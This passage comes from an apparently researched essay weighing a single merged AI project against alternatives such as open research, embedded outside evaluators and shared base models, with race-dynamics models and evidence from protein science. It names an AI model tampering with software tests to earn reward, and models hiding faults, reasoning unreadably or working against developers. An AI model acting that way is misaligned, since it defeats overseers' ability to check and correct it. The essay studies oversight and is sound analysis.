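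A single project could also try to lower its own *c*. The techniques that Dung and Mai found least prone to the shared failures are expensive or produce weaker models. They doubt that private companies afraid of falling behind will pay for these techniques, but think a well-funded public programme might. Such a programme would have to fund teams that disagreed with its main approach, and keep funding them when their models came out worse.

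## Positions between the two

Four alternatives to a simple merger would provide some of the promised benefits of a single project, such as more time for repairs and a wider view of other people's models, without giving one owner open-ended control. Two keep the companies separate, the third merges only the training of the largest base models, and the fourth is a single project with critics built into it.

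### Separate companies with open research

Kokotajlo's proposal for 10,000 outside researchers has since grown into a much larger plan. In July 2026 he and five co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They call the policy behind it Plan A and present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the companies stay separate, dozens of them in several countries catch up with the leaders, and nearly all their research is public.

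The *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes that companies keep their own research data centres, but on shared campuses where American and Chinese monitors log what everyone does. Code, prompts and the models' written reasoning would go into a database that outsiders could query. Anyone could buy computing time on the campus and run experiments on a half-trained model, with the same access as the company's own researchers. The models' weights and much of the training data would stay hidden, even from those researchers.

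The plan caps outgoing data at about one megabyte per second to make it hard to smuggle weights out. A report of a few pages would take a fraction of a second to send, while a terabyte of weights would take more than 11 days even if nobody else used the connection. People would bid for this capacity at auction, and a copy of whatever they took out would go into a free public database.

In the invented example, a programmer at another company could read the grader's code and notice that it never checks whether all the tests ran. She wouldn't need permission or any suspicion that something was wrong. But if the fault came from the training data, the cause might be in the part that nobody is allowed to look at.

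The authors also expect openness to weaken the race. At present, people can read much of a model's reasoning in English, which is a useful check. A company might give up that check and let its models reason in "neuralese", internal signals that people can't read, because this could make them more capable. A company that refuses may fall behind one that doesn't. If all research were public, rivals could copy the method immediately, so the company would give up the check for almost no lead. Openness might also discourage other expensive research, including safety research, because rivals could copy that for free too.

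Outsiders currently see far less. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, describes the limits in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR had to show that each question it asked a company was clearly connected to misalignment risk, and it couldn't just ask for a detailed description of the training process. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door, without seeing the blueprints. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could discuss them. When the group could talk to more people, many new considerations came up.

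### Objections to Plan A

Public research would also reach people who don't follow the rules. The transparency plan estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak. The figure would fall to 47% if researchers worked behind a security boundary and released only redacted reports, and to 14% if the researchers themselves couldn't leave. The plan describes these as very rough guesses by people who aren't security experts. It accepts the highest figure because it treats bad regulation as a greater concern than secret projects. By these estimates, switching to redacted reports would prevent only about three in ten of the leaks.

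One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which limits on giant data centres wouldn't help much. The reader would allow only people with security clearance to share advanced research. One of the plan's authors replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge safety cases, but was open to stricter rules given enough political support.

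Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's case against centralising, has a different worry, reported in the AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*. Plan A lets companies keep adding computing power but restrains their research. Davidson calls the extra computers "dry tinder" because companies could quickly turn them all to improving AI if the agreement broke down. A variant of the plan would limit computing power instead, which might also be easier to enforce.

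One drawback acknowledged in the transparency plan is that companies might avoid tests that could embarrass them, since they couldn't hide the results. Outsiders could run many of those tests themselves, so this seems a smaller problem than who decides what to do about a bad result.

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses on that question. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it, which would undermine safety tests done before release. Chinese regulators think the research is fine and American regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban. The plan has no other procedure for settling such disputes, except that each country can destroy the other's AI computers and lose its own in return. In nuclear deterrence, the critique argues, radar can show that missiles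 are in the air, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous.

One of the plan's authors replied that open research with improvised bargaining would still be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better procedure. That may be right, but a president with only weak evidence of a hidden fault is unlikely to persuade another president. According to the critique, China is also unlikely to think it needs such an invasive deal, since it is perhaps only eight months behind in AI and is ahead in many other industries. The critique adds that monitoring the world's AI computers would let governments read much of what people say to AI systems. The plan's author answered that the United States would be more eager for a deal if China caught up, and that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives.

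### Common rules and outside evaluators

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepts that safety work needs more time, but he wouldn't merge the companies or open their research to everyone. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, but that researchers can learn a lot from today's models. He believes that slowing down to gain even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could let researchers greatly reduce the risk. Under his approach, companies would keep training models but take longer to align and safeguard them.

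Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, so they could check whether it kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators also matter for the later steps, because no company will want to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals are slowing down too.

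Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay appeared, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its own models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and set up an independent board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The accord doesn't name a common auditor or a testing method, although the companies will meet to agree on standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"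 crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the day's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." So the accord offers some outside checking but doesn't seem to offer more time.

### The first evaluators

By 15 October, Anthropic had six METR employees working inside the company. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Other evaluators work under tighter limits. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants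 s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic holds back the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

A pilot review at OpenAI over the summer found faults in the company's monitoring system, which OpenAI says it has fixed, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes some of the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave the models an incentive to work against their developers, whether the models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the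 reasoning behind such attempts. OpenAI may redact confidential information, but may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

These terms fall short of employee-like access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the assessors' teams and can choose which staff they speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains in WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. She says interviewing employees is important because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to talk to other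 employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the companies in general haven't kept the full promise, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

For example, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that the grader never counted the tests, Apollo could check the code. But if she said that her manager had ignored her warning, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

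Even generous access does little for evaluators who don't have time to use it. The outside team that investigated July's Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the team, later said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so its blind spots could affect both companies, much as Irregular's faulty test environment affected three. Its team at Anthropic can't share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, so no one at METR may be able to compare the two companies' models freely. METR's job is to verify, assess and report. It can embarrass a company by reporting a fault, but it can't order either company to stop.

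### One maker of base models

Governments could give one public body the exclusive right to train the largest base models, and let companies license them. A base model is the product of the first stage of training, and has learned to predict text but not yet to work as an assistant. The companies would adapt the models in later stages, for example by rewarding them for completing tasks, and compete for customers.

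No company could then get ahead by rushing out a larger base model. The public body could study each one for a year and withhold it if the results were bad. A common base model would also make problems easier to trace. If five companies adapted the same model and all five versions tampered with software tests, investigators would first suspect the base model. If only the two companies that used the same grader had the problem, investigators would first suspect the grader.

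But in the invented example the tampering began after base training, when the company started to reward clean test logs. The public body would have had no reason to see it. Companies might also shift their competition to this later stage. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR's work at OpenAI will focus on the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). A body that controlled only base training would have no authority over such a run unless its licences also covered adaptation.

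Every product would also inherit the same base model's faults. If each base model has a one in ten chance of a serious hidden fault, five companies that each train their own have a 41% chance that at least one is faulty. Sharing one base model would reduce that chance to 10%, but it would raise the chance that all five products are faulty from one in 100,000 to one in ten. If a single faulty model is enough to cause a catastrophe, the shared base model looks safer. If sound models could help people notice and contain a faulty one, five separate base models would be better.

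### One project with critics inside

Hastings-Woodhouse accepts a single US government project but wants it to have seven safety features. Four of them relate to the worry about shared blind spots. One is the dissent channel described earlier. The project would also keep risk monitoring separate from development, so that developers working to a deadline wouldn't judge their own model. It would give each alignment research agenda its own team. A board would have binding authority, so the project's leaders couldn't ignore its warnings.

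That last feature would give the project's critics more power than METR has at Anthropic or OpenAI. But the board could only act on problems that the dissenters and monitors found and managed to report to it. All three groups would depend on the same government for their jobs or budgets. The project could also drop its own rules later, as Hadshar and Davidson warn.

Giving each research agenda one team would make methods more varied, but it could leave nobody outside a team with the expertise to check its work. If only one group knew how to interpret a model's internal workings, the others might have to take its word that the model was sound. Someone would also have to draw up the list of agendas, and an approach that person hadn't thought of wouldn't get a team.

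### What each arrangement claims to supply

| Ground for a single project | Open research (Plan A) | Common rules and evaluators | Shared base models | One project with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No race | Rivals can copy any advance, so being first is worth less | A slower race, if companies and governments coordinate | No race in base training, but one in adaptation | None inside the project; foreign rivals may remain |
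| Time for slow checking | Superintelligence delayed until 2040 | An extra year or two | As long as the public body wants, before each base model's release | As long as the board insists on, if no rival is close |
| Pooled experts | Anyone can study the latest models | Small outside teams in each company | Pooled for base training only | Pooled, with one team for each agenda |
| One view of models and data | Almost everything except weights and some data | Parts of one company at a time | Base models, and adapted ones if licences require it | All of the project's models |
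| Power to stop | Bargaining between governments | Company boards, and later perhaps law | The public body can withhold the next base model | A board with binding authority |

Plan A would let the most people look for faults, but the decision to stop would have to be negotiated. A single project with a strong board could stop more easily, but fewer people could tell the board that the project should stop.

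### Inspectors before a joint laboratory

One argument made in 2026 is that governments should set up an inspectorate before they build any joint laboratory. The inspectorate would check what others were building but wouldn't develop AI itself. A joint laboratory would need one anyway, because an exclusive right to train large models is worth little if nobody can tell who else is training them. The inspectorate would still be useful if the governments never agreed on a laboratory. If they built the laboratory first, its inspectors would probably answer to governments that had already spent heavily on it.

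Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* illustrates the work involved. Under the plan, the United States and China would trace AI chips, partly through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move them to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could visit. The plan estimates that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, leaving 15,000 in every million unaccounted for. The equipment to monitor the data centres would take another year or two to get ready.

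The companies could keep racing during that time, and a government that expected AGI within two years might reasonably refuse to wait. Inspectors would also find counting chips much easier than recognising a model that was hiding a fault. Outside evaluators are now getting some practice with the harder task. The METR researcher on Planned Obsolescence describes METR's job as prototyping a more limited form of transparency, since full openness would require companies to give up extremely valuable secrets. If evaluators at several companies recorded the faults they found that the company's own staff had missed, governments would have some evidence of how far insiders share blind spots before deciding whether to merge any projects.

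## Does competition weaken safety work, and would a merger end it?

Supporters of a merger start from the claim that rivals push each other to skimp on safety. Bostrom and two colleagues modeled this claim mathematically. Their model mostly supports it, but also suggests that some kinds of openness between rivals could make a race more dangerous.

### A race between unequal teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. If *µ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping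 on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The researchers then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

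Suppose two teams have skills of 1.6 and 1.2, with *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2. How safely they behave depends on what they know.

If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both take full precautions. Cutting its safety by 0.01 would raise a team's chance of winning by half a percentage point. But the team already had an even chance of winning, and in the cases where it would have won anyway, it would now run a 1% risk of disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so skimping isn't worthwhile and the risk of disaster is zero.

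If each team knows only its own skill, each chooses a safety level equal to half its skill. The stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.8 and wins by a score of 0.8 to 0.6, with a 20% risk of disaster.

If both teams know both skill levels, the stronger team risks being overtaken if it chooses a safety level above its lead of 0.4. At 0.5, for example, its score would be 1.1, and the weaker team could beat that by taking almost no precautions. So the stronger team chooses 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%.

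These two teams are close in skill. If the weaker team's skill were only 0.5, a leader that knew this could take full precautions and still win. The table averages over all possible skill levels, using the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Weight of skill (*µ*) | Risk if teams know no skills | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
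| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In the model, more enmity between teams never makes the race safer, and the danger never rises when skill counts for more. Extra teams usually add risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own skill. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With enmity (*e*) at 1 and the weight on skill (*µ*) at 10, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

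A single team would win whatever it did, so it would have no reason to skimp on safety. This argument for a merger depends on two generous assumptions. In the model, only a rival makes a team hurry, and a team that chooses total safety always achieves it. But the engineers in the invented example could take all the precautions they knew of and still miss the tampering. The model therefore supports a merger as a way to make developers willing to take precautions, but it can't show whether those precautions would work.

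### What rivals should know about each other

The finding about information seems to be a problem for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open with each other. Kokotajlo, for instance, wants them to publish what their best internal systems can do. In the model, a leading company could use that information to work out how far it can cut safety and still stay ahead.

The effect isn't universal. When enmity and the weight of skill are both low, teams that already know their own skill are better off also knowing everyone else's. With two teams and both values at 0.5, sharing this knowledge cuts the risk from 78% to 67%. The risk would be lower still, at 50%, if no team knew even its own skill, but companies can't go back to that because they release their models and public rankings compare them within days.

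The teams in the model also can't make agreements to take more precautions, because neither could check whether the other had complied. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could coordinate to escape the equilibrium when a race is especially dangerous, but warn that secrecy can hinder the trust this requires. Amodei's outside evaluators are supposed to provide a way to check compliance. Telling a rival "we have retrained the model and verified the repair" makes an agreement easier to keep, whereas telling it "we are two months behind you" without an agreement might only encourage both sides to hurry.

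Plan A's near-total openness would shrink the leader's lead, but it would also make being first worth less, which resembles lowering enmity (*e*). When everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead falls from 0.4 to 0.2 and *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, safety stays at 0.4. Openness would therefore make the leader more careful only if it reduced *e* by a larger proportion than it reduced the lead.

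### Why the fear of disaster may not help

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that once a race has started, fear of a disaster that could kill everyone won't restrain the developers.

Suppose a company believes that if it doesn't deploy its AI first, its rival will deploy one next month, and that either AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The disaster would hurt both companies equally, whoever caused it. Waiting wouldn't reduce that risk, so the company compares only the value of winning with the value of losing. It makes the same choice whether the disaster would cost a billion dollars or destroy the world. Tan expects smaller accidents to do little to deter companies, because they don't reduce the prize for winning.

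The argument depends on the belief that the rival will deploy anyway. If waiting might persuade the rival to wait too, the size of the disaster matters again. Tan discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which two players choose whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's model starts later, with both players already racing.

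Tan also finds remedies other than a merger. Making developers liable for disasters would raise the cost of unsafe deployment, and making the winner share its gains with the losers would reduce the reward for being first. A merger is an extreme kind of sharing, because all the teams have the same owner. But separate companies could sign a contract to share a large part of their AGI profits, which would remove some of the pressure to race and let each keep its own staff and methods.

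### Protein structures solved in a hurry

Scientists race too, because the first to publish a discovery gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied how this race affects structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records objective measures of how precise each structure is and how well it fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure quality separately from the author's fame or the protein's importance.

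Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein structure would have looked before anyone worked on it by predicting its citations from facts such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. Teams were about 60% more likely to race for the more important structures. Biologists finished these structures about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. The quality gap also appeared among projects by the same scientist, so it didn't arise just because careless scientists chose important proteins.

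Important proteins might be harder to work on. Adjusting for protein size made little difference, but size isn't the only source of difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics consortia, whose researchers had less reason to race. These are publicly funded groups whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible, and they publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. They deposited 4,219 of the 20,434 structures in the study.

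These researchers spent slightly more time on important proteins than on unimportant ones. The quality of their work also fell as importance rose, but much less steeply. If hidden difficulty affected both groups equally, the remaining difference between them is the effect of competition. By this estimate, competition shortened work on important structures by over four months and lowered their quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, that would move an average structure down to about the 34th percentile. Hill and Stein consider the estimate conservative because the consortia may have felt some competition too.

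They also ran an experiment with 309 structural biologists, asking each to imagine a project with promising early results. Those who read that another team was almost certainly working on something similar expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that they were probably alone. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of quality control. The questions were hypothetical and only about one in ten of those invited answered in full, but scientists in most of the other fields surveyed responded similarly.

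This is good evidence that racing makes careful people less careful, but it's weaker evidence for a merger. The consortia were only part of the field, alongside university and industry labs, and they were more careful with important proteins apparently because they had less to gain from publishing first. Structural biologists also once had a custom that helped them avoid racing. If someone announced that they had grown crystals of a protein, often the hardest step, others usually left them to work out its structure. This custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained, which is a discouraging precedent for informal restraint between AI companies.

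Competing labs eventually corrected most of the damage. Later versions of the same structures closed about 75% of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the researchers usually had to repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. These scientists could also see which structures needed work, because the archive included a quality score for each one. AI developers have no such score for concealed faults, and a repair made three years late may be useless if the model has already escaped human control.

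### A safety policy that depends on rivals

AI companies don't publish records that would allow a similar study, but Anthropic has openly made its precautions depend on its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

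The condition resembles the model's result for teams that know each other's skill, where the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic reasons similarly. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argues that if it slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Any company that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can make the same argument, so they could all keep going because of it.

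The earlier pledge may have been weaker than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, explains that Anthropic could always revise its policy. Earlier versions said that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post accepts that Anthropic had let people believe it was binding itself to pause. The new wording is therefore partly a more honest description of an existing condition. It also doesn't show that Anthropic's safety work has become worse. The company still waits 14 days before using new models to build others, whether or not its rivals do the same.

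Anthropic had another reason for the change, which matters more for error correction. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level of capability would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. GovAI reports that, in Anthropic's view, this gave the company an incentive not to declare it.

A merger wouldn't necessarily solve that problem. If the managers of a single project had promised to deliver AGI to a government by a certain date, and a bad test result would halt work for six months, the deadline, like pressure from a competitor, would give them a reason to avoid the test or argue about what the result meant.

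### Competing to look safer

Competition can also improve safety. Forethought suggests that companies might publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and build safer systems if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer. It calls this a race to the top, but is unsure whether it would outweigh the race to the bottom.

Something like this happened in September 2026, when Altman matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators. A single project would have had no rival to match. But the access OpenAI later agreed to was narrower, which suggests that competition does more to make companies announce commitments than to make them follow through.

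The difference between visible and hidden faults explains part of this. Suppose a company could fix a fault for $20 million, and would lose $50 million in sales if customers discovered it. If they are sure to discover it, the repair saves money. If the chance is only one in ten, the expected loss is $5 million, and the company saves money by leaving the fault alone. An outside evaluator who raised that chance to one in two would raise the expected loss to $25 million, and the repair would be worthwhile again.

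Competition can encourage companies to fix hidden faults, but only if somebody exposes them. Rivals expose some of them, though usually only after a model's release.

Forethought also points out that supporters of a merger should compare it with a regulated race rather than an unregulated one, since governments could require all companies to meet the same safety standards. Such standards would make it harder for any company to get ahead by skimping on safety, and Forethought considers them fairly feasible among Western companies. A merger would then achieve less, because there would be less of a race left to end.

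### Racing inside the project and against China

Forethought warns that teams inside a single project could still race each other. The biologists in Hill and Stein's study competed for personal credit, and researchers in a merged project would presumably still want promotion, computing power and the chance to lead the next big training run. They would probably care less about which team won than rival companies do. In the two-team model with *µ* at 2, where each team knows both teams' skills, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.25 cuts the risk from 42% to 12%. The project's managers could reduce the risk further by not letting a team proceed until it had verified its repairs, provided the managers weren't in a hurry themselves.

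A Western merger would also leave China outside. Suppose five teams, four American and one Chinese, have an enmity of 0.5 towards each other. With *µ* at 2 and everyone's skill known, the risk is 45%. If the American teams merge, leaving two teams, and enmity stays at 0.5, the risk falls to 23%. But if the merger makes the race openly national and raises enmity to 1, the risk falls only to 42%. These numbers are illustrative and don't include any skill the American teams might gain by merging.

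A merger might well give the American project a larger lead by combining several companies' computing power. In principle, the project could use that lead to work on safety, but Forethought gives several reasons why this might not work. China could merge its own projects in response, perhaps more efficiently, and keep the gap the same or narrow it. A large American project could also become bureaucratic and less inventive. China might try harder to steal the project's models, or try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Forethought is uncertain about the net effect, but its best guess is that the race between the two countries would intensify.

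China's response to an American merger would depend partly on whether China is already racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung concluded that it did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and urged the United States to avoid provoking it. If they are right, a merger meant to win the race could help start it. In 2024, an official US commission recommended that Congress create a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Chinese leaders would have little reason to see such a project as a safety measure.

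*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), an earlier paper by two of the same philosophers, starts with the usual argument for racing, which treats it as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country scores higher by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

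The philosophers object that one country's choice can affect the other's. Suppose China were 20% likely to race if the United States held back and 90% likely if the United States raced. Holding back would then give the United States an average of 2.4 points, and racing 2.2. If China were 90% likely to race in either case, holding back would give only 0.3 points. The philosophers use the scores only to rank the outcomes, so the exact figures don't mean much. They also think the usual argument overstates the benefits of racing. A government considering a merger would need some idea of how likely China is to race in each case, and nobody has measured this.

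China's response to a merger might depend as much on the merged project's purpose as on its size. A project that accepted foreign inspectors and published limits on its training might worry China less than several secretive companies that all claim to be racing. But Forethought expects that a project created partly to beat China could find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even if its lead were larger than any member company's had been.

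## Is alignment research short of time or short of different ideas?

Ending a race gives alignment researchers more time, which they may need for slow experiments and for developing difficult theory. If so, the case for a single project is strong, provided that the merger delays AGI. But if most researchers are pursuing the same few approaches and none of these will work, an extra year won't help much, and independent groups with other approaches would be more useful.

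### A job that takes 25 years

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment non-profit, gave an example of how a project could have plenty of staff and still run out of time. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. 180 people could finish 900 of these in five years by each taking a five-year piece, though Soares thinks a more realistic figure is 1,800 people over ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The remaining 100 person-years consist of four 25-year pieces that extra staff can't speed up. Four researchers could work on these side by side, but the whole job would still take at least 25 years.

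Those 25 years are serial time, the calendar time that research needs however many people work on it. If AGI is 26 years away, the project has barely enough time to finish. If something brings AGI forward by two years, the project fails, even if it also gains all 900 person-years of work that can be divided among researchers. Soares was criticising researchers who justify speeding up AI development on the grounds that their work also helps alignment, but a race between companies also shortens the time available.

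He thinks theoretical work is mostly serial. Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry each seem to have required someone to spend years rethinking the basic concepts. A field can also build on slightly wrong concepts until a younger generation learns them well enough to see what is wrong and replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough. Observing how existing models behave is much easier to divide among many people working at once.

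Amodei is more hopeful about such observations and wants to use a slowdown to study today's models. Soares had already rejected a similar argument, that alignment would become easier once researchers had an artificial mind to study. He expected only a handful of years to remain at that point. Even if many more people then joined the field, he didn't think it was being held back by the kind of work they could divide among themselves.

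One reader objected that Soares's examples all come from mathematics and theoretical work, whereas engineering is easier to divide among many people and speeds up in wartime. Another answered that many engineers can help only after someone has worked out in principle how to solve the problem, and that nobody had done this for alignment. In the invented example, once the company knows its grader is at fault, fifty engineers could probably rebuild and test it faster than five. It's much less clear whether recognising any model that hides its aims will take a new theory or just many more experiments.

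Soares's example is also discouraging for a merger. If AGI were ten years away and a merger gained two more, the project would still be 13 years short, and Plan A's ten-year delay wouldn't be enough either. But the figures are illustrative, and Soares says his real view is more complicated. If alignment were equally likely to take any time from 0 to 30 years, each extra year would add about three percentage points to the chance of finishing in time.

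### Researchers who don't "stack"

Soares also claims that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled researchers wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He observes that each capable newcomer with a vision sets off in a new direction. He thinks Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two influential alignment researchers, don't speed up each other's work, and that a third such person doesn't speed up either of them. He does think good support staff and an occasional like-minded colleague might double a leading researcher's speed. Soares has tried a few ways of getting leading researchers to combine their efforts and failed, though he allows that others might succeed.

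In his simplest version of the problem, every research direction would succeed after 30 years, so pursuing more of them saves no time. More directions help a little if they differ in length. If each is equally likely to take anything from 20 to 40 years, a single direction takes 30 years on average and the quickest of four takes 24. Four researchers who could divide one 30-year direction perfectly among themselves would need only seven and a half years.

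This weakens the argument for pooling talent, because fifty experts might pursue the same unrelated programmes whether they work under one owner or five. But it strengthens the argument for gaining time, because if extra staff can't finish the work sooner, researchers need a later deadline.

Pooling might still help people find colleagues they work well with. In a later discussion of Soares's argument, one participant with experience in academia guessed that between one in 200 and one in 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would make each other more productive on a new problem. Five companies with ten experts each have 225 pairs of colleagues, so they would have about one good match at best. A merged team of fifty has 1,225 pairs, so it would have between one and six. If the guess is right, that would be a gain, although researchers from separate companies can also meet at conferences.

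So far, we have assumed that every direction would eventually succeed. If most are dead ends, the number of directions matters more. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of being workable, independently of the others, and a workable one is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 30 years. The table shows the chance that at least one succeeds before AGI arrives.

| Directions | AGI in 8 years | AGI in 15 years | AGI in 20 years | AGI in 30 years |
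|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 12% | 23% | 41% |
| 20 | 0% | 40% | 64% | 88% |

With only eight years, more research directions don't help. With five directions and 15 years, quadrupling the number of directions would help about as much as doubling the time. A merger that gained five years but cut twenty directions to five would lower the chance of success from 40% to 23%. If it gained the five years and kept all twenty directions, the chance would rise to 64%.

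A lot therefore depends on how the managers of a merged project assign its staff. If they think adding researchers to one approach will keep speeding it up, they will want to put everyone on the most promising approach. If they are wrong, they will have closed down the alternatives and gained little speed.

### Sharing less and learning more

Researchers can also abandon a good approach without any manager telling them to. In the 2007 paper *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman gives an example of four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with an old one they already understand well. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment she thinks is better, so only two test the new one.

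The new treatment really is better, but both of these researchers are unlucky. Each gets a result that had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. If all four share their results, even the most optimistic puts the chance that the new treatment is better at 46%. They all go back to the old treatment, which can't teach them anything about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have put the chance at about 56% and kept testing.

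Zollman then simulated groups of researchers choosing repeatedly between two options. In some groups, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only her two neighbours' results, while in others everyone saw all the results. The rings took longer to settle but were right more often. In a ring, a run of unlucky results misleads only a few people, so someone is more likely to keep testing the better option and eventually convince the rest. Rings take longer because good results also spread more slowly.

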